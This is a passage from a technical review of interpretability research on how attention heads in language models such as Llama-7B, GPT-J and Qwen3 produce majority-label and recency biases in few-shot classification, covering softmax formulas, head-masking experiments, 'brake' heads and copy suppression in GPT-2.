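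It's less clear that the attention follows similarity. The two forms have the same texts in the same order and differ only in their labels, so "foo" moves from the last two demonstrations to the first two. A head that always favours recent labels would show the same shift. Yu and Ananiadou include position in their account, and their separate tests of recency confirm that it matters. The best support for the division of labour between keys and values comes from newer models. Gao and Gao found that swapping the labels in these models acts through the values at the label positions, whereas replacing a demonstration's sentence with one of the other class, while keeping its label, acts through the keys.

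The heads also have fixed preferences, which the similarity account leaves out. The percentages above imply that when "bar" is correct, the "foo" heads in Llama-7B still put roughly 0.58 of their attention on "foo" and only 0.11 on "bar". The new input weakens or strengthens this preference but does not reverse it. In GPT-J, the value-output vectors of the "bar" heads favour "bar" even at "foo" positions, by 0.25 in label log-odds, compared with 1.66 at "bar" positions. Such a head would add a constant bias towards "bar" to any signal from the demonstrations. With six heads on each side, these biases may cancel, but not necessarily.

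### How label counts enter the softmax

Attention weights come from a softmax, so they sum to one, and more weight on one label position leaves less for the others. Suppose a head matches the query equally well to four label positions, two "foo" and two "bar", and gives no weight to the rest of the prompt. Each position gets a quarter of the attention, so each label gets half. If one "foo" demonstration is removed, the three remaining positions get a third each. The share of "foo" falls from a half to a third and that of "bar" rises to two thirds, although the query matches each remaining demonstration as well as before.

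The general case adds little difficulty. Let $n_f$ and $n_b$ be the numbers of "foo" and "bar" demonstrations, $s_f$ and $s_b$ the scores that the query and key vectors give to each, and $r$ the total weight of all other positions. The attention to "foo" is

$$A_f = \frac{n_f e^{s_f}}{n_f e^{s_f} + n_b e^{s_b} + r}$$

and likewise for $A_b$. The denominator and $r$ drop out of the ratio:

$$\log \frac{A_f}{A_b} = (s_f - s_b) + \log \frac{n_f}{n_b}$$

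The first term depends on the query and the second only on the label counts. With two "bar" demonstrations and one "foo", the head attends equally to both labels only if the query matches "foo" better by log 2, about 0.69. At seven to one, the required margin is 1.95. If the value-output vectors contribute $+c$ to the label log-odds at full attention to "foo" and $-c$ at full attention to "bar", the head adds $c(A_f - A_b)$. In the example above, removing the "foo" demonstration changes this contribution from zero to $-c/3$. Majority label bias can therefore arise even when the head reads each demonstration correctly.

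The formula may also explain the sudden collapse that Liu observed in Qwen3-8B when the number of "cat" labels rose from seven to eight out of eight. A strong enough match with the one remaining "dog" example can still overcome the majority, but once all eight labels are "cat", a label-reading head has no "dog" to attend to. Liu instead suggests that the model's belief in a constant answer crosses a threshold. Measuring attention at each mix of labels would help decide between the two explanations.

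The formula is less reliable for long prompts. Gao and Gao fitted a version of it to prompts with twelve demonstrations and found that it overestimated attention to matching labels in prompts with eighteen.

### The imbalance test and the fix

To test the explanation, Yu and Ananiadou deleted the last demonstration from prompts whose answer was "foo", leaving two "bar" demonstrations and one "foo". In both models, the total attention of the "foo" heads to "foo" fell and that of the "bar" heads to "bar" rose. These changes are expected from the softmax, but the test is weak because a softmax has to redistribute the attention that the deleted label received. The deleted demonstration was also nearest to the query, so the label counts and the order changed together.

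A second set of prompts gives better evidence. Each prompt had two to four demonstrations per label in random order, and the answer was again always "foo". Yu and Ananiadou randomly deleted either one "foo" demonstration or one "bar" demonstration. Deleting a "foo" demonstration lowered accuracy and deleting a "bar" demonstration raised it in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, all except financial news in GPT-J. Recency can explain less of this effect, since the deleted demonstration could be anywhere in the prompt.

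They used the same prompts to test a fix that amplifies the rarer label. At each position where that label stands, they took the weighted value-output vector of each selected head, multiplied it by

$$a = 0.03 \times \frac{\text{count of the more frequent label}}{\text{count of the rarer label}}$$

and added the result to the final residual stream. With three "bar" and two "foo" demonstrations, $a$ is 0.045. This gives the rarer label a small push that bypasses all later layers.

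The fix reduced the accuracy changes caused by the deletions by 29.1% on average in Llama-7B and 14.9% in GPT-J. The effect was fairly consistent in Llama-7B. On Amazon reviews, for instance, the two changes added up to 23 percentage points before the fix and 17 after. GPT-J had less bias to remove, between 3 and 8 points per dataset, and on financial news the fix increased it from 4 points to 6. GPT-J's per-dataset results, rounded to whole points, add up to a reduction of about 24%, not 14.9%, so the exact size of its improvement is uncertain.

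Most of the majority effect remains in both models. A smaller change in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Because the correct answer was always "foo", deleting a "bar" demonstration made the models more accurate, and a fix that cancels this change makes them less accurate. Yu and Ananiadou don't report whether accuracy improves on a mixture of "foo" and "bar" queries. The method needs access to the model's internals and to the label counts, which the user can read off the prompt.

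Amplifying a label cannot help when that label is missing, and masking heads may not help either. Liu studied the all-"cat" prompts in Pythia-1B by transplanting head outputs from a run on the same query with correctly labelled demonstrations. Transplanting the outputs of four of the model's 128 heads closed 87.6% of the gap in the probability of "dog". When Liu instead masked the heads that contributed most directly to the error by setting them to zero, the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy on balanced prompts fell. The results are compatible because the transplanted outputs bring in information about "dog" from the other prompt, while masking removes only some of the heads that copy "cat". The loss on balanced prompts suggests that the masked heads promote labels in general, not just in this failure.

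### When the majority is evidence

Following the majority is not always a mistake. If someone draws the demonstrations at random from the same population as the query, the label counts show how common each label is, and a good classifier should use that. Bayes' rule says how:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{foo} \mid x)}{P(\text{bar} \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{foo})}{P(x \mid \text{bar})} + \log \frac{P(\text{foo})}{P(\text{bar})}$$

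This has the same form as the attention formula, with one term for how well the input fits each label and another for how common the labels are. The match is only partial because the formula gives the ratio of the attention shares, while a head's contribution to the label log-odds depends on their difference. With a small sample, the estimated odds should also be less extreme than the raw counts. After seven "bar" demonstrations and one "foo", Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to each count before dividing, gives odds of 4 to 1 for "bar" instead of 7 to 1.

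The bigger problem is that people often choose demonstrations to illustrate a task, and then the label counts are a poor guide to the next input's label. Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of labels in their original GPT-3 tests while about half of the film reviews were positive, so following the majority could only mislead. Standard measures of the bias don't separate this situation from one where the counts reflect how common each label is. *BiasICL* measures how far the average prediction moves when the share of positive demonstrations changes, so it would also count a justified adjustment as bias.

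Accurate label counts can still lead to a bad classifier. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a step in a chain of reasoning is correct, using 7,032 steps from five kinds of problem. The models see 128 to 1,024 earlier labeled steps, of which 66 to 95% are correct. Most of the new steps are correct too, so a model that always answers "correct" can reach high accuracy without catching any errors. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy, the mean of accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on incorrect steps, which gives any constant answer 50%. Its own predictor, with Qwen3.5-27B as the encoder, scored 92.6% on this measure and 94.4% on ordinary accuracy, so a classifier can do well on this task without relying on the majority label.

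Liu accepts that a Bayesian view can explain the all-"cat" result, but argues that another result contradicts it. Four models received eight demonstrations labelled with a random mix of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". They put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct description of the query. According to Liu, a Bayesian learner should treat such varied nonsense as uninformative. The labels don't help predict which nonsense word comes next, but eight in a row are good evidence that the ninth label will also be nonsense. The result therefore does little to show that the models were wrong to avoid "dog".

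### Label reading in small trained transformers

Researchers can watch these heads form more easily in a small model trained from scratch than in a large one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each prompt contained images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image of one of those characters. The labels were drawn at random from a set of five, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt.

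Early in training, accuracy stayed at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the prompt, but it weighted them about equally and ignored which image matched. It learned the harder skill of matching images later, when accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

By the end of training, several heads performed the same function. The strongest could solve 98% of the prompts with all other second-layer heads turned off, yet masking just that head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Zeroing heads one at a time, one of the two methods Yu and Ananiadou used, can therefore fail to reveal useful heads.

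Singh and colleagues also found some specialisation by label. They forced each head to attend only to the correct label, so any remaining errors had to come from copying. The strongest head made relatively more mistakes on two of the five labels, and two heads that formed later made almost none on those two. This suggests that later heads learn to correct the weaknesses of earlier ones, but Singh and colleagues call their evidence mixed. The effect is also small, since the strongest head made only 58 mistakes in 78,400 prompts in this test. This specialisation also differs from that of the "foo" heads in Llama-7B, whose value-output vectors are similarly strong for both labels and whose preference lies mostly in where they attend.

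When the whole task had only two labels, the small networks sometimes developed a head that Singh and colleagues call an anti-induction head. It attends to the wrong label, and the network subtracts that label from a copy of both labels. A head that attends to a label therefore does not necessarily promote it, so one has to examine the head's output as well.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, used a task that copying cannot solve. Their networks learned three assignments of labels to the same inputs. Each prompt showed four inputs with labels from one assignment, followed by an input that was not among the four. The network had to work out which assignment was in use and recall the label it gave to the last input.

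A network with one head per layer learned this in three phases. In the first, it used only the query and got 30 to 40% right. In the second, the first layer attended to the label words and the second layer attended to the query, and accuracy rose to about 75%. In the third, the first layer combined each demonstration's input with its label, the second layer read the combined information, and accuracy reached 100%.

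In the second phase, the network reads labels without matching them to their inputs. Accuracy also rose at the start of this phase on prompts whose labels had been shuffled among the demonstrations, which breaks every match between input and label. When Minegishi and colleagues restricted a network to the second phase's attention pattern, its accuracy levelled off at the same level as in that phase.

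However, this circuit does not pull towards the majority label. Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simplified version with two assignments, in which every input has a different label under each. That leaves two candidate labels for the query. No input or label occurs twice in a prompt, so if one candidate appears among the demonstrations, it belongs to another input and the other candidate must be correct. With $K$ inputs and four demonstrations, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess between the two:

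$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right)$$

This gives 79% for 8 inputs and 56% for 32, close to the results from the trained networks. Here, a label is less likely to be predicted if it appears in the prompt, the opposite of majority label bias.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits could explain why large models often perform well with random labels. Their evidence from a pretrained model is weaker. They gave GPT2-XL film reviews with two demonstrations each and averaged the attention over all heads in each layer. In the early layers, the label words attended more to their own reviews, and in the middle and later layers, the last position attended more to the label words. This order matches the third phase, in which the network combines inputs with labels before reading them, but it is not evidence that GPT2-XL contains a circuit that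 reads labels alone.

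## Attention heads that favour the last demonstration

An attention head can cause recency bias by attending more to the label nearest the query than to the other labels, regardless of the query's content. When the labels are balanced, label counts can't explain this bias.

### Two heads in the same layer

Zhou and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that favours the last demonstration. Each prompt had one positive and one negative film review as demonstrations, followed by one of 40 test reviews, half of them positive. They compared how much two heads in layer 16 attended to each demonstration's label word. They ignored attention to the reviews themselves because earlier work had found that later layers get information from demonstrations mainly through their labels.

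Head 29, identified in a search for biased components, attended much more to the second demonstration than to the first, whether the test review was positive or negative. It still attended more to the second when the demonstrations were swapped, so its attention followed position rather than the word "positive". Its output also favoured the label it attended to, so the bias reaches the residual stream. Head 29 is one of eight heads that the search often flagged as biased across tasks, so its behaviour is probably not limited to film reviews.

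Head 19 gave the two demonstrations almost equal attention on average, but for individual reviews it usually attended more to the one with the correct label. Choosing the label with more attention classified 35 of the 40 reviews correctly (87.5%), about the same as the whole model's average of 87.2% on this dataset with one demonstration per class. With only 40 reviews, the head's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%. Positive and negative reviews shift the attention in opposite directions, and these shifts largely cancel out in the average. Average attention alone therefore can't show whether a head's attention depends on the query.

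Zhou and colleagues chose these two heads for contrast, and their comparison doesn't measure how much head 29 changes the model's final answer. Other heads may offset its effect, including some whose output Gao and Gao found to count against the most recent label.

### A position term in the attention score

Yu and Ananiadou point out that the query and key vectors, whose product is a label's attention score, contain information about position as well as content. They propose that this "position term" raises attention to later labels in the twelve label-reading heads.

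As a simplification, let the score of demonstration $i$ be $s_i + \beta_i$, where $s_i$ measures how well its content matches the query and $\beta_i$ is a bonus for its position. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the ratio of two attention weights is

$$\frac{A_i}{A_j} = e^{s_i - s_j} \cdot e^{\beta_i - \beta_j}$$

Adding log 2, or about 0.69, to a label's attention score doubles its attention relative to the other labels. Suppose a prompt has two positive demonstrations followed by two negative ones, all four match the query equally well, and a head attends only to their labels. Without a bonus, each label gets 25% of the attention. With a bonus of 0.69 for the last label, it gets 40% and the other three get 20% each, so "Negative" has 60% and "Positive" has 40%. If the head contributes +1.6 to the label log-odds at full attention to "Positive" and −1.6 at full attention to "Negative",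 it adds 1.6 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.32. Putting the negative demonstrations first would change this to +0.32 for the same query.

This bonus is too small to explain the strongest recency effect that Zhao and colleagues saw in GPT-3, where one final "Negative" outweighed three "Positive" labels. Doubling its attention weight would give the "Negative" only 40% of the attention, against 60% for the three "Positive" labels. The bonus would have to exceed log 3, about 1.1, to outweigh three equally good matches, unless part of the effect comes from elsewhere.

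In many models, nothing in the architecture forces the bonus to favour later labels. Llama and GPT-J use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that grow with their positions. As a result, position enters the score directly only through the distance $d$ between the two. For given content, the score is a sum of cosines, $s(d) = \sum_k w_k \cos(d\theta_k + \psi_k)$, where the rotation speeds $\theta_k$ are fixed and $w_k$ and $\psi_k$ depend on the content. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, use this to compare two items with the same content, one at distance $d_1$ and the other further away at $d_2$:

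$$s(d_1) - s(d_2) = 2 \sum_k w_k \sin(m\theta_k + \psi_k)\, \sin\!\left(\frac{\delta\theta_k}{2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the two distances and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The terms can be positive or negative, so the nearer item can score higher or lower than the farther one. This fits the two heads in layer 16, which use the same encoding although only one favours the last demonstration. The preference must depend on the query and key vectors that each head has learned to compute.

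Attention can favour the start of a prompt as well as the end. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) measured attention while a model looked up one value in a list of 50 key-value pairs. In the layers involved in retrieval, the correct pair got more attention when it was near the start or the end of the prompt than when it was in the middle.

Even a head that favours recent items can give most of its attention to older ones. Guo and colleagues reassigned a variable several times in a prompt and asked for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the same variable. They attribute this to the combined attention that the old values receive. In the example above, an item with double weight outweighs one other item, equals two combined and falls short of three. Position still mattered in their dialogue tests.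 When they moved a mention of an old value closer to the question without changing any of the messages, Qwen gave old values 36.7% of the time instead of 14.8%, even though the mention described the value as outdated. GPT-4o gave no old values in either case.

### What the last position has already absorbed

In Yu and Ananiadou's account, position also matters earlier in the network. Before the label-reading heads act, heads in the shallow layers gather information about the query into the last position. They also gather some information about the demonstrations. If they gather more from nearby demonstrations, the query vector will partly resemble the most recent inputs.

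The first version of Yu and Ananiadou's paper relied on this route alone. It used the toy prompt "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:" and assumed that the last position contains 80% "one" and 20% "two", its neighbour. If the two "foo" demonstrations come first, the neighbour is "like", so the last position contains 80% "one" and 20% "like".

Suppose that two numbers or two sentiment words match with a score of 1, and a number and a sentiment word match with a score of 0. In the original order, the last position scores 1 against the "foo" demonstrations and 0 against the "bar" ones, so "foo" gets 73% of the attention to labels. After the reordering, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the share for "foo" drops to 65%. The order can therefore change the result even if no head prefers later positions at this stage.

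The first version reports that two heads in GPT-2 Large attended much less to the correct labels when those labels were far from the query. Either route would produce this result, so a test has to remove one of them to separate their effects.

### Reversing the order and removing the position term

For their later experiments on Llama-7B and GPT-J, Yu and Ananiadou reversed the two halves of each prompt:

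```
S0: bar   S1: bar   S2: foo   S3: foo   S4:
S2: foo   S3: foo   S0: bar   S1: bar   S4:
```

The reversal keeps every text with its label, and "foo" is correct in both prompts. This isolates the effect of position better than swapping the labels, which also changes the text each label belongs to. In both models, the reversal made the "foo" heads attend less to "foo" and the "bar" heads attend more to "bar".

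Yu and Ananiadou then removed the position term from the twelve heads and recomputed the attention. With rotary encoding, this presumably means skipping the rotation. Attention to nearby labels fell and attention to distant labels rose, which supports the idea that these heads favour later positions. The two orders still gave different results. They attribute the remaining difference to the shallow layers, which this change did not alter.

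They also propose removing the position term as a fix for recency bias. They tested this on the two orders above and two mixed ones, so that two orders ended in "foo" and two in "bar". They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four orders, which would be zero if order made no difference. The fix reduced it by 23.4% on average in Llama-7B and by 10.6% in GPT-J. The spread of the heads' attention fell by more, 40.1% in Llama-7B and 37.7% in GPT-J.

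The fix reduced the spread in accuracy from about 31 percentage points to 24 in Llama-7B and from 38 to 34 in GPT-J, but both models remain very sensitive to order. In Llama-7B, the spread on the news-topic dataset AGNews fell from 42 points to 39. If the two orders ending in "foo" had the same high accuracy and the two ending in "bar" had the same low accuracy, a spread of 39 points would mean a gap of more than 65 points between the two pairs. In GPT-J, nearly half of the total improvement came from AGNews, where the spread fell from 27 points to 16. On the other four datasets, it fell by only 1 to 5 points.

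The remaining gap probably has several causes. The twelve heads still receive a query vector that has absorbed nearby demonstrations, and other heads keep their position terms. The residual stream also contains position information that doesn't come from a head's own encoding, and *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* argues that this information contributes to position bias. The fix may also be limited by how it works. Yu and Ananiadou compare it to a shortcut from each head to the final residual stream, which would skip later layers. Those layers can matter, since Gao and Gao found heads in the last six layers of Qwen3-4B that turn what the label-collecting heads gather into logits.

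As with their fix for majority label bias, a smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, and Yu and Ananiadou don't report the average accuracy after the fix.

### Recency in function-vector heads

A broader group of heads carries information about the task as a whole. The sum of their outputs at the last position is called a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream of a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. If these heads favour recent demonstrations, they could affect predictions in many kinds of task.

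*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion. To find the heads, the researchers took prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from prompts with correct answers, and checked how much more probable the right answer became. They found 20 to 70 heads per model. The prompts contained three, five or ten demonstrations of tasks that map one word or name to another, such as a country to its capital or a verb to its past tense.

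They first blocked attention between demonstrations, so that each one was processed alone and only the last position could draw on all of them. This comes closer to isolating the effect of position, because no demonstration's key vector can contain information about earlier demonstrations. On ordinary tasks, where every demonstration clearly shows the same rule, position explained most of the attention pattern, and later demonstrations generally got more weight. But the last position can still take in information from nearby demonstrations in the early layers, so the test doesn't rule out a cause other than position.

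To summarise the pattern, Wang and colleagues computed the centre of attention, the average position of the demonstrations weighted by the attention each one gets. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages over the five ordinary tasks are:

| Demonstrations | Even attention | Demonstrations isolated | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.18 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 5.99 | 5.56 |

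Letting the demonstrations attend to one another slightly strengthens the recency preference when there are three of them. When there are ten, it moves the centre earlier by 0.13 to 0.66 positions in all five tasks and, on average, nearly removes the preference.

The preference is mild even when the demonstrations are isolated. If attention rose in a straight line over ten demonstrations, a centre of 5.99 would mean that the first received 7.3% of the attention and the last 12.7%. If the last five demonstrations in a classification prompt shared a label, that label would get 57% of the attention. The averages may hide individual heads with a much stronger preference, like head 29 in Llama-2-7B.

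Wang and colleagues also measured how much each demonstration contributes to the function vector, which is close to a weighted sum of the vectors from the individual demonstrations. In the capitals task, the last of five isolated demonstrations had the largest weight, 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the first. In the intact model, the last had a weight of 0.18 and the second had the largest, 0.36. Three of the other four ordinary tasks showed a similar change. Matching parks to countries showed the reverse. However, its five weights for the intact model are identical to those listed for isolated demonstrations in English-French translation, which suggests a misprint.

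The content of demonstrations affects attention more when some of them are ambiguous. "Let → let" could illustrate either the past tense or plain copying, while "make → made" can only illustrate the past tense. The heads gave more attention to unambiguous demonstrations, even when each was processed alone. When Wang and colleagues replaced the key vectors of ambiguous demonstrations with those from unambiguous ones, this preference disappeared and attention again depended mostly on position.

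Unambiguous demonstrations receive a larger share of attention when they can attend to one another. In past-tense prompts where three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous, their share in Gemma-2-2B rose from 32%, close to an even share, to 61%. A strong difference in content can therefore outweigh the position term.

To test whether this redirected attention improves the function vector, Wang and colleagues combined query and key vectors from isolated runs with value vectors from intact runs, and vice versa. They then added each function vector to prompts without demonstrations and measured accuracy. On ambiguous tasks, the queries and keys from intact runs improved accuracy by at least 5 percentage points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt setting, and the values did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither produced a gain that large in 48 of 90 combinations. A recency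 preference probably does little harm on ordinary tasks because every demonstration shows the same rule. In classification, the demonstrations have different labels, so the same preference can change the answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested the source of the preference for unambiguous demonstrations by replacing the query vector at the last position with one from an altered prompt. On most ambiguous tasks, a query vector from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations weakened the preference. One from a prompt with a different query mainly reduced total attention to demonstrations. These results differ from Yu and Ananiadou's account, in which heads attend to demonstrations according to their similarity to the query. The difference may come from the tasks, since any clear example of the past tense helps with a new verb, whereas a classifier needs the label of the query's own class.

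## Attention heads that push against the most recent label

A head that favours the last demonstration biases the whole model only if other heads don't cancel its effect. Gao and Gao studied how three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) classify short sentences, and found heads that can cancel it. Most of their prompts contain four to twelve demonstrations with two labels, often arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". They traced the computation from the demonstrations to the answer, including both the opposing heads and the heads they oppose.

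They measured the margin, which is the log-odds in favour of the correct label. To locate a step in the computation, they copied activations between two prompts that differed in one sentence, one label or the query. They also masked heads by replacing their outputs with average outputs. They compared each chosen set of heads with random heads from the same layers and retested it on new prompts.

### Storing and retrieving a label

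In this account, the residual stream at each label word stores the label and the class of the preceding sentence. Later heads read the label through the value vectors and the class through the key vectors. In Qwen, the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect of swapping the two labels. The sentence's class affected the margin much more than its wording did. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, whereas replacing it with one of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08.

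About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class into the slots. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and masking six of them did no more damage than masking six random heads. Some classes never reach the slots. When the class depended on whether a word had some property such as parity, the model stayed at 50% accuracy. Adding a class signal to the slots and the query by hand raised accuracy to 71%, so the later steps can work when given the signal that the model fails to supply.

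About ninety heads in Qwen's upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from the last position to slots whose class matches the query's and copy their labels. Two heads supply much of the information about the query's class. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt whose query belonged to the other class produced 40% of the full change in the margin. In SmolLM3 and Llama, this information comes from more heads.

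Masking twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 in Qwen and 0.56 in Llama, while masking random sets of heads had almost no effect. In SmolLM3, on prompts with four demonstrations, masking twenty readers lowered the margin by 1.32, while masking random heads lowered it by 0.05. No single reader has a large effect, and the most important one in Qwen accounts for 0.09. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads.

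### The repeat signal

A reader must always attend somewhere, so when these readers have nothing to copy, they attend to the first position in the prompt, which is called an attention sink. When four demonstrations had four different labels, one Qwen reader put 91% of its attention there.

A repeated label draws attention away from the sink. Sixteen duplicate-token heads in Qwen's first ten layers attend from each label to earlier copies of the same word. Other heads then collect this information at the last position, where it forms a single direction in the residual stream. The signal along this direction averaged about +18 in prompts with repeated labels and −21 in matching prompts without repeats. Masking the sixteen heads lowered the signal in prompts with repeats from +18.3 to −0.3, whereas masking sixteen random heads moved it by at most 0.7. The sixteen heads therefore account for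 about half of the difference between the two kinds of prompts, and Gao and Gao don't know what produces the other half.

They then added the signal to prompts without repeats. In three strong readers, this lowered the sink's attention score by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels' scores, which multiplies attention to those labels, relative to the sink, by about 6 to 38. Adding a random direction of the same size changed the score by at most 0.2.

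In the attention formula for label-reading heads, the sink is part of $r$, which cancels in a comparison of the two labels. The repeat signal therefore mainly affects how much a head copies rather than which label it favors. It can amplify a majority or recency bias but is unlikely to create one.

A version of this formula described 127 of 140 Qwen heads and 124 of 125 Llama heads to within 0.1 in prompts with twelve demonstrations. It also predicted attention fairly well when each class had only one demonstration. It overestimates attention in longer prompts because each head's total attention to the matching labels hardly grows as their number increases. One Qwen reader gave a total of 0.18 to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine.

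The sink carries some information, since replacing its value vector with one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50. Llama's answers also depend less on the repeat signal than Qwen's do. With four different labels in the prompt, Llama still answered with a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen. Masking the duplicate-token heads changed the signal in all three models, but Gao and Gao consider the link from these heads to the answer established only in Qwen.

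Results from a small transformer trained from scratch suggest why such a signal develops. The signal formed when the correct answer after a set of unrepeated labels was a new label, so that copying was a mistake, but not when copying always worked.

### Heads that act as brakes

Qwen also has heads whose removal helps. Gao and Gao masked heads one at a time and picked out 24, in layers 22 to 34, that lowered the margin. They call these heads brakes. Masking all 24 on new prompts raised the margin by 1.39 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), nearly tripling it, while masking 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. In Llama, masking a set of 24 raised the margin by 1.90, against 0.12 for random heads, although no single head had an effect above 0.12. With six demonstrations instead of twelve, masking the Llama set raised the margin by 0.57, against 0.16 for random heads.

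These numbers show that the brakes suppress the correct label, but the evidence linking them to recency comes from the order of the demonstrations. The readers' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label to the last, so with equally good matches, the last label would get 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. Gao and Gao compared Qwen's margin with the position of the last demonstration of the query's class. With twelve demonstrations, the intact model showed no overall preference for recent labels, but masking the brakes made it favour whichever label came last. With six demonstrations, the brakes produced a preference against the last label.

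The cancellation is only approximate for individual prompts. On half of them, shuffling the twelve demonstrations changed the margin by more than 1. SmolLM3 has similar suppressing heads, and three heads account for most of its order effect. Gao and Gao did not run the order test in Llama, so the heads that suppress labels in that model may not correct for recency.

Heads that push against the most recent label act on the logits after other heads have copied a label. Changing where heads attend can also reduce recency bias. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads favour recent demonstrations less when ten demonstrations can attend to one another.

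Some heads that push against the most recent label also weaken the influence of a label word's ordinary meaning. Gao and Gao used labels such as "animal" and "food", first in their natural roles and then swapped. Half the sum of the margins in these two conditions measures how much the answer follows the demonstrations, and half the difference measures how much it follows the words' meaning. For Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 with natural labels and 0.35 with swapped labels, which gives 2.87 for the demonstrations and 2.52 for the meaning.

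They repeated this in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, masking one head at a time. In total, the brakes reduced the meaning part by 1.7 in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. The margin with exchanged labels rose from −0.03 to 1.05. Four models are too few to establish that the brakes caused this improvement, especially since the readers also grew stronger.

It's unclear how training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, since recency bias should reduce accuracy more on those prompts. But after 400 steps, masking the brakes raised the margin by 1.32, compared with 1.44 after fine-tuning on few demonstrations. Their evidence also covers only short sentences, mostly two classes, and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

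### How masking can create a bias

Masking the heads that push against the last label greatly increases the average margin in Qwen, which means that these heads also suppress the correct label when it isn't last. If they pushed only against the last label, they would lower the margin when the correct label came last and raise it when the wrong label came last. Over many random orders these effects would cancel, so masking the heads should hardly change the average.

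The following invented numbers combine both effects for a query that only weakly matches its class:

| Last label in the prompt | Readers | Brakes | Margin | Margin with brakes masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +1.6 | −1.4 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Wrong label | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The intact model predicts the correct label in both orders. Masking the heads that push against the most recent label raises the average margin from 0.2 to 0.6, but makes the model wrong whenever the wrong label comes last. Masking can therefore raise the average margin while lowering accuracy and introducing a recency bias.

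The table also shows why one can't judge a head in isolation. The brakes look strongly biased because their contribution changes by 2.0 depending on which label comes last. But the readers' contribution changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the whole model has no recency bias. The bias measured in a model's answers is the net result of such contributions, so a model with no measured bias may still contain strongly biased heads, some of which may be correcting others. Any search that selects heads by their own preference, possibly including the one in *UniBias*, risks selecting a head that corrects another. To find out whether masking a head helps, one has to run the whole model with the demonstrations in several orders.

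### Copy suppression in GPT-2

The best-known opposing head is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had tested the model on unfinished sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary then gives milk to someone. The right continuation is "John", the name that appears only once. This head lowered the logit of "John", which made it look harmful. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that on ordinary web text the head reduces the model's prediction error overall.

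The head acts when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they might predict "love" again. The head then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues found this suppression in the head's weights. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. When they removed everything from the head except this mechanism, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

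Like this head, Qwen's brakes lower the logit of a word that other heads are copying. However, copy suppression alone may not explain how they correct recency bias. If a head reduced each label's logit in proportion to how strongly other heads promoted it, the gap between the labels would shrink, but the same label would still win. To reverse an error caused by recency, the brakes must suppress the last label disproportionately, for example by attending to it more.

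Copy suppression also complicates masking experiments. When McDougall and colleagues masked the three main heads that copy the correct name, later heads partly compensated for the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation because they had less copying to suppress. Masking a copying head can therefore understate its contribution. The later of the two suppressing heads also backs up the earlier one, so masking only the earlier one can understate its contribution too.

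### Opposing heads during training and in other tasks

Checkpoints from early in training can show copying before suppression has developed. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used the same kind of sentence with Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Early on, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time. The head that later suppresses the repeated name gave that name less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, as the model's accuracy began to recover, the head gave the repeated name 85% of its attention.

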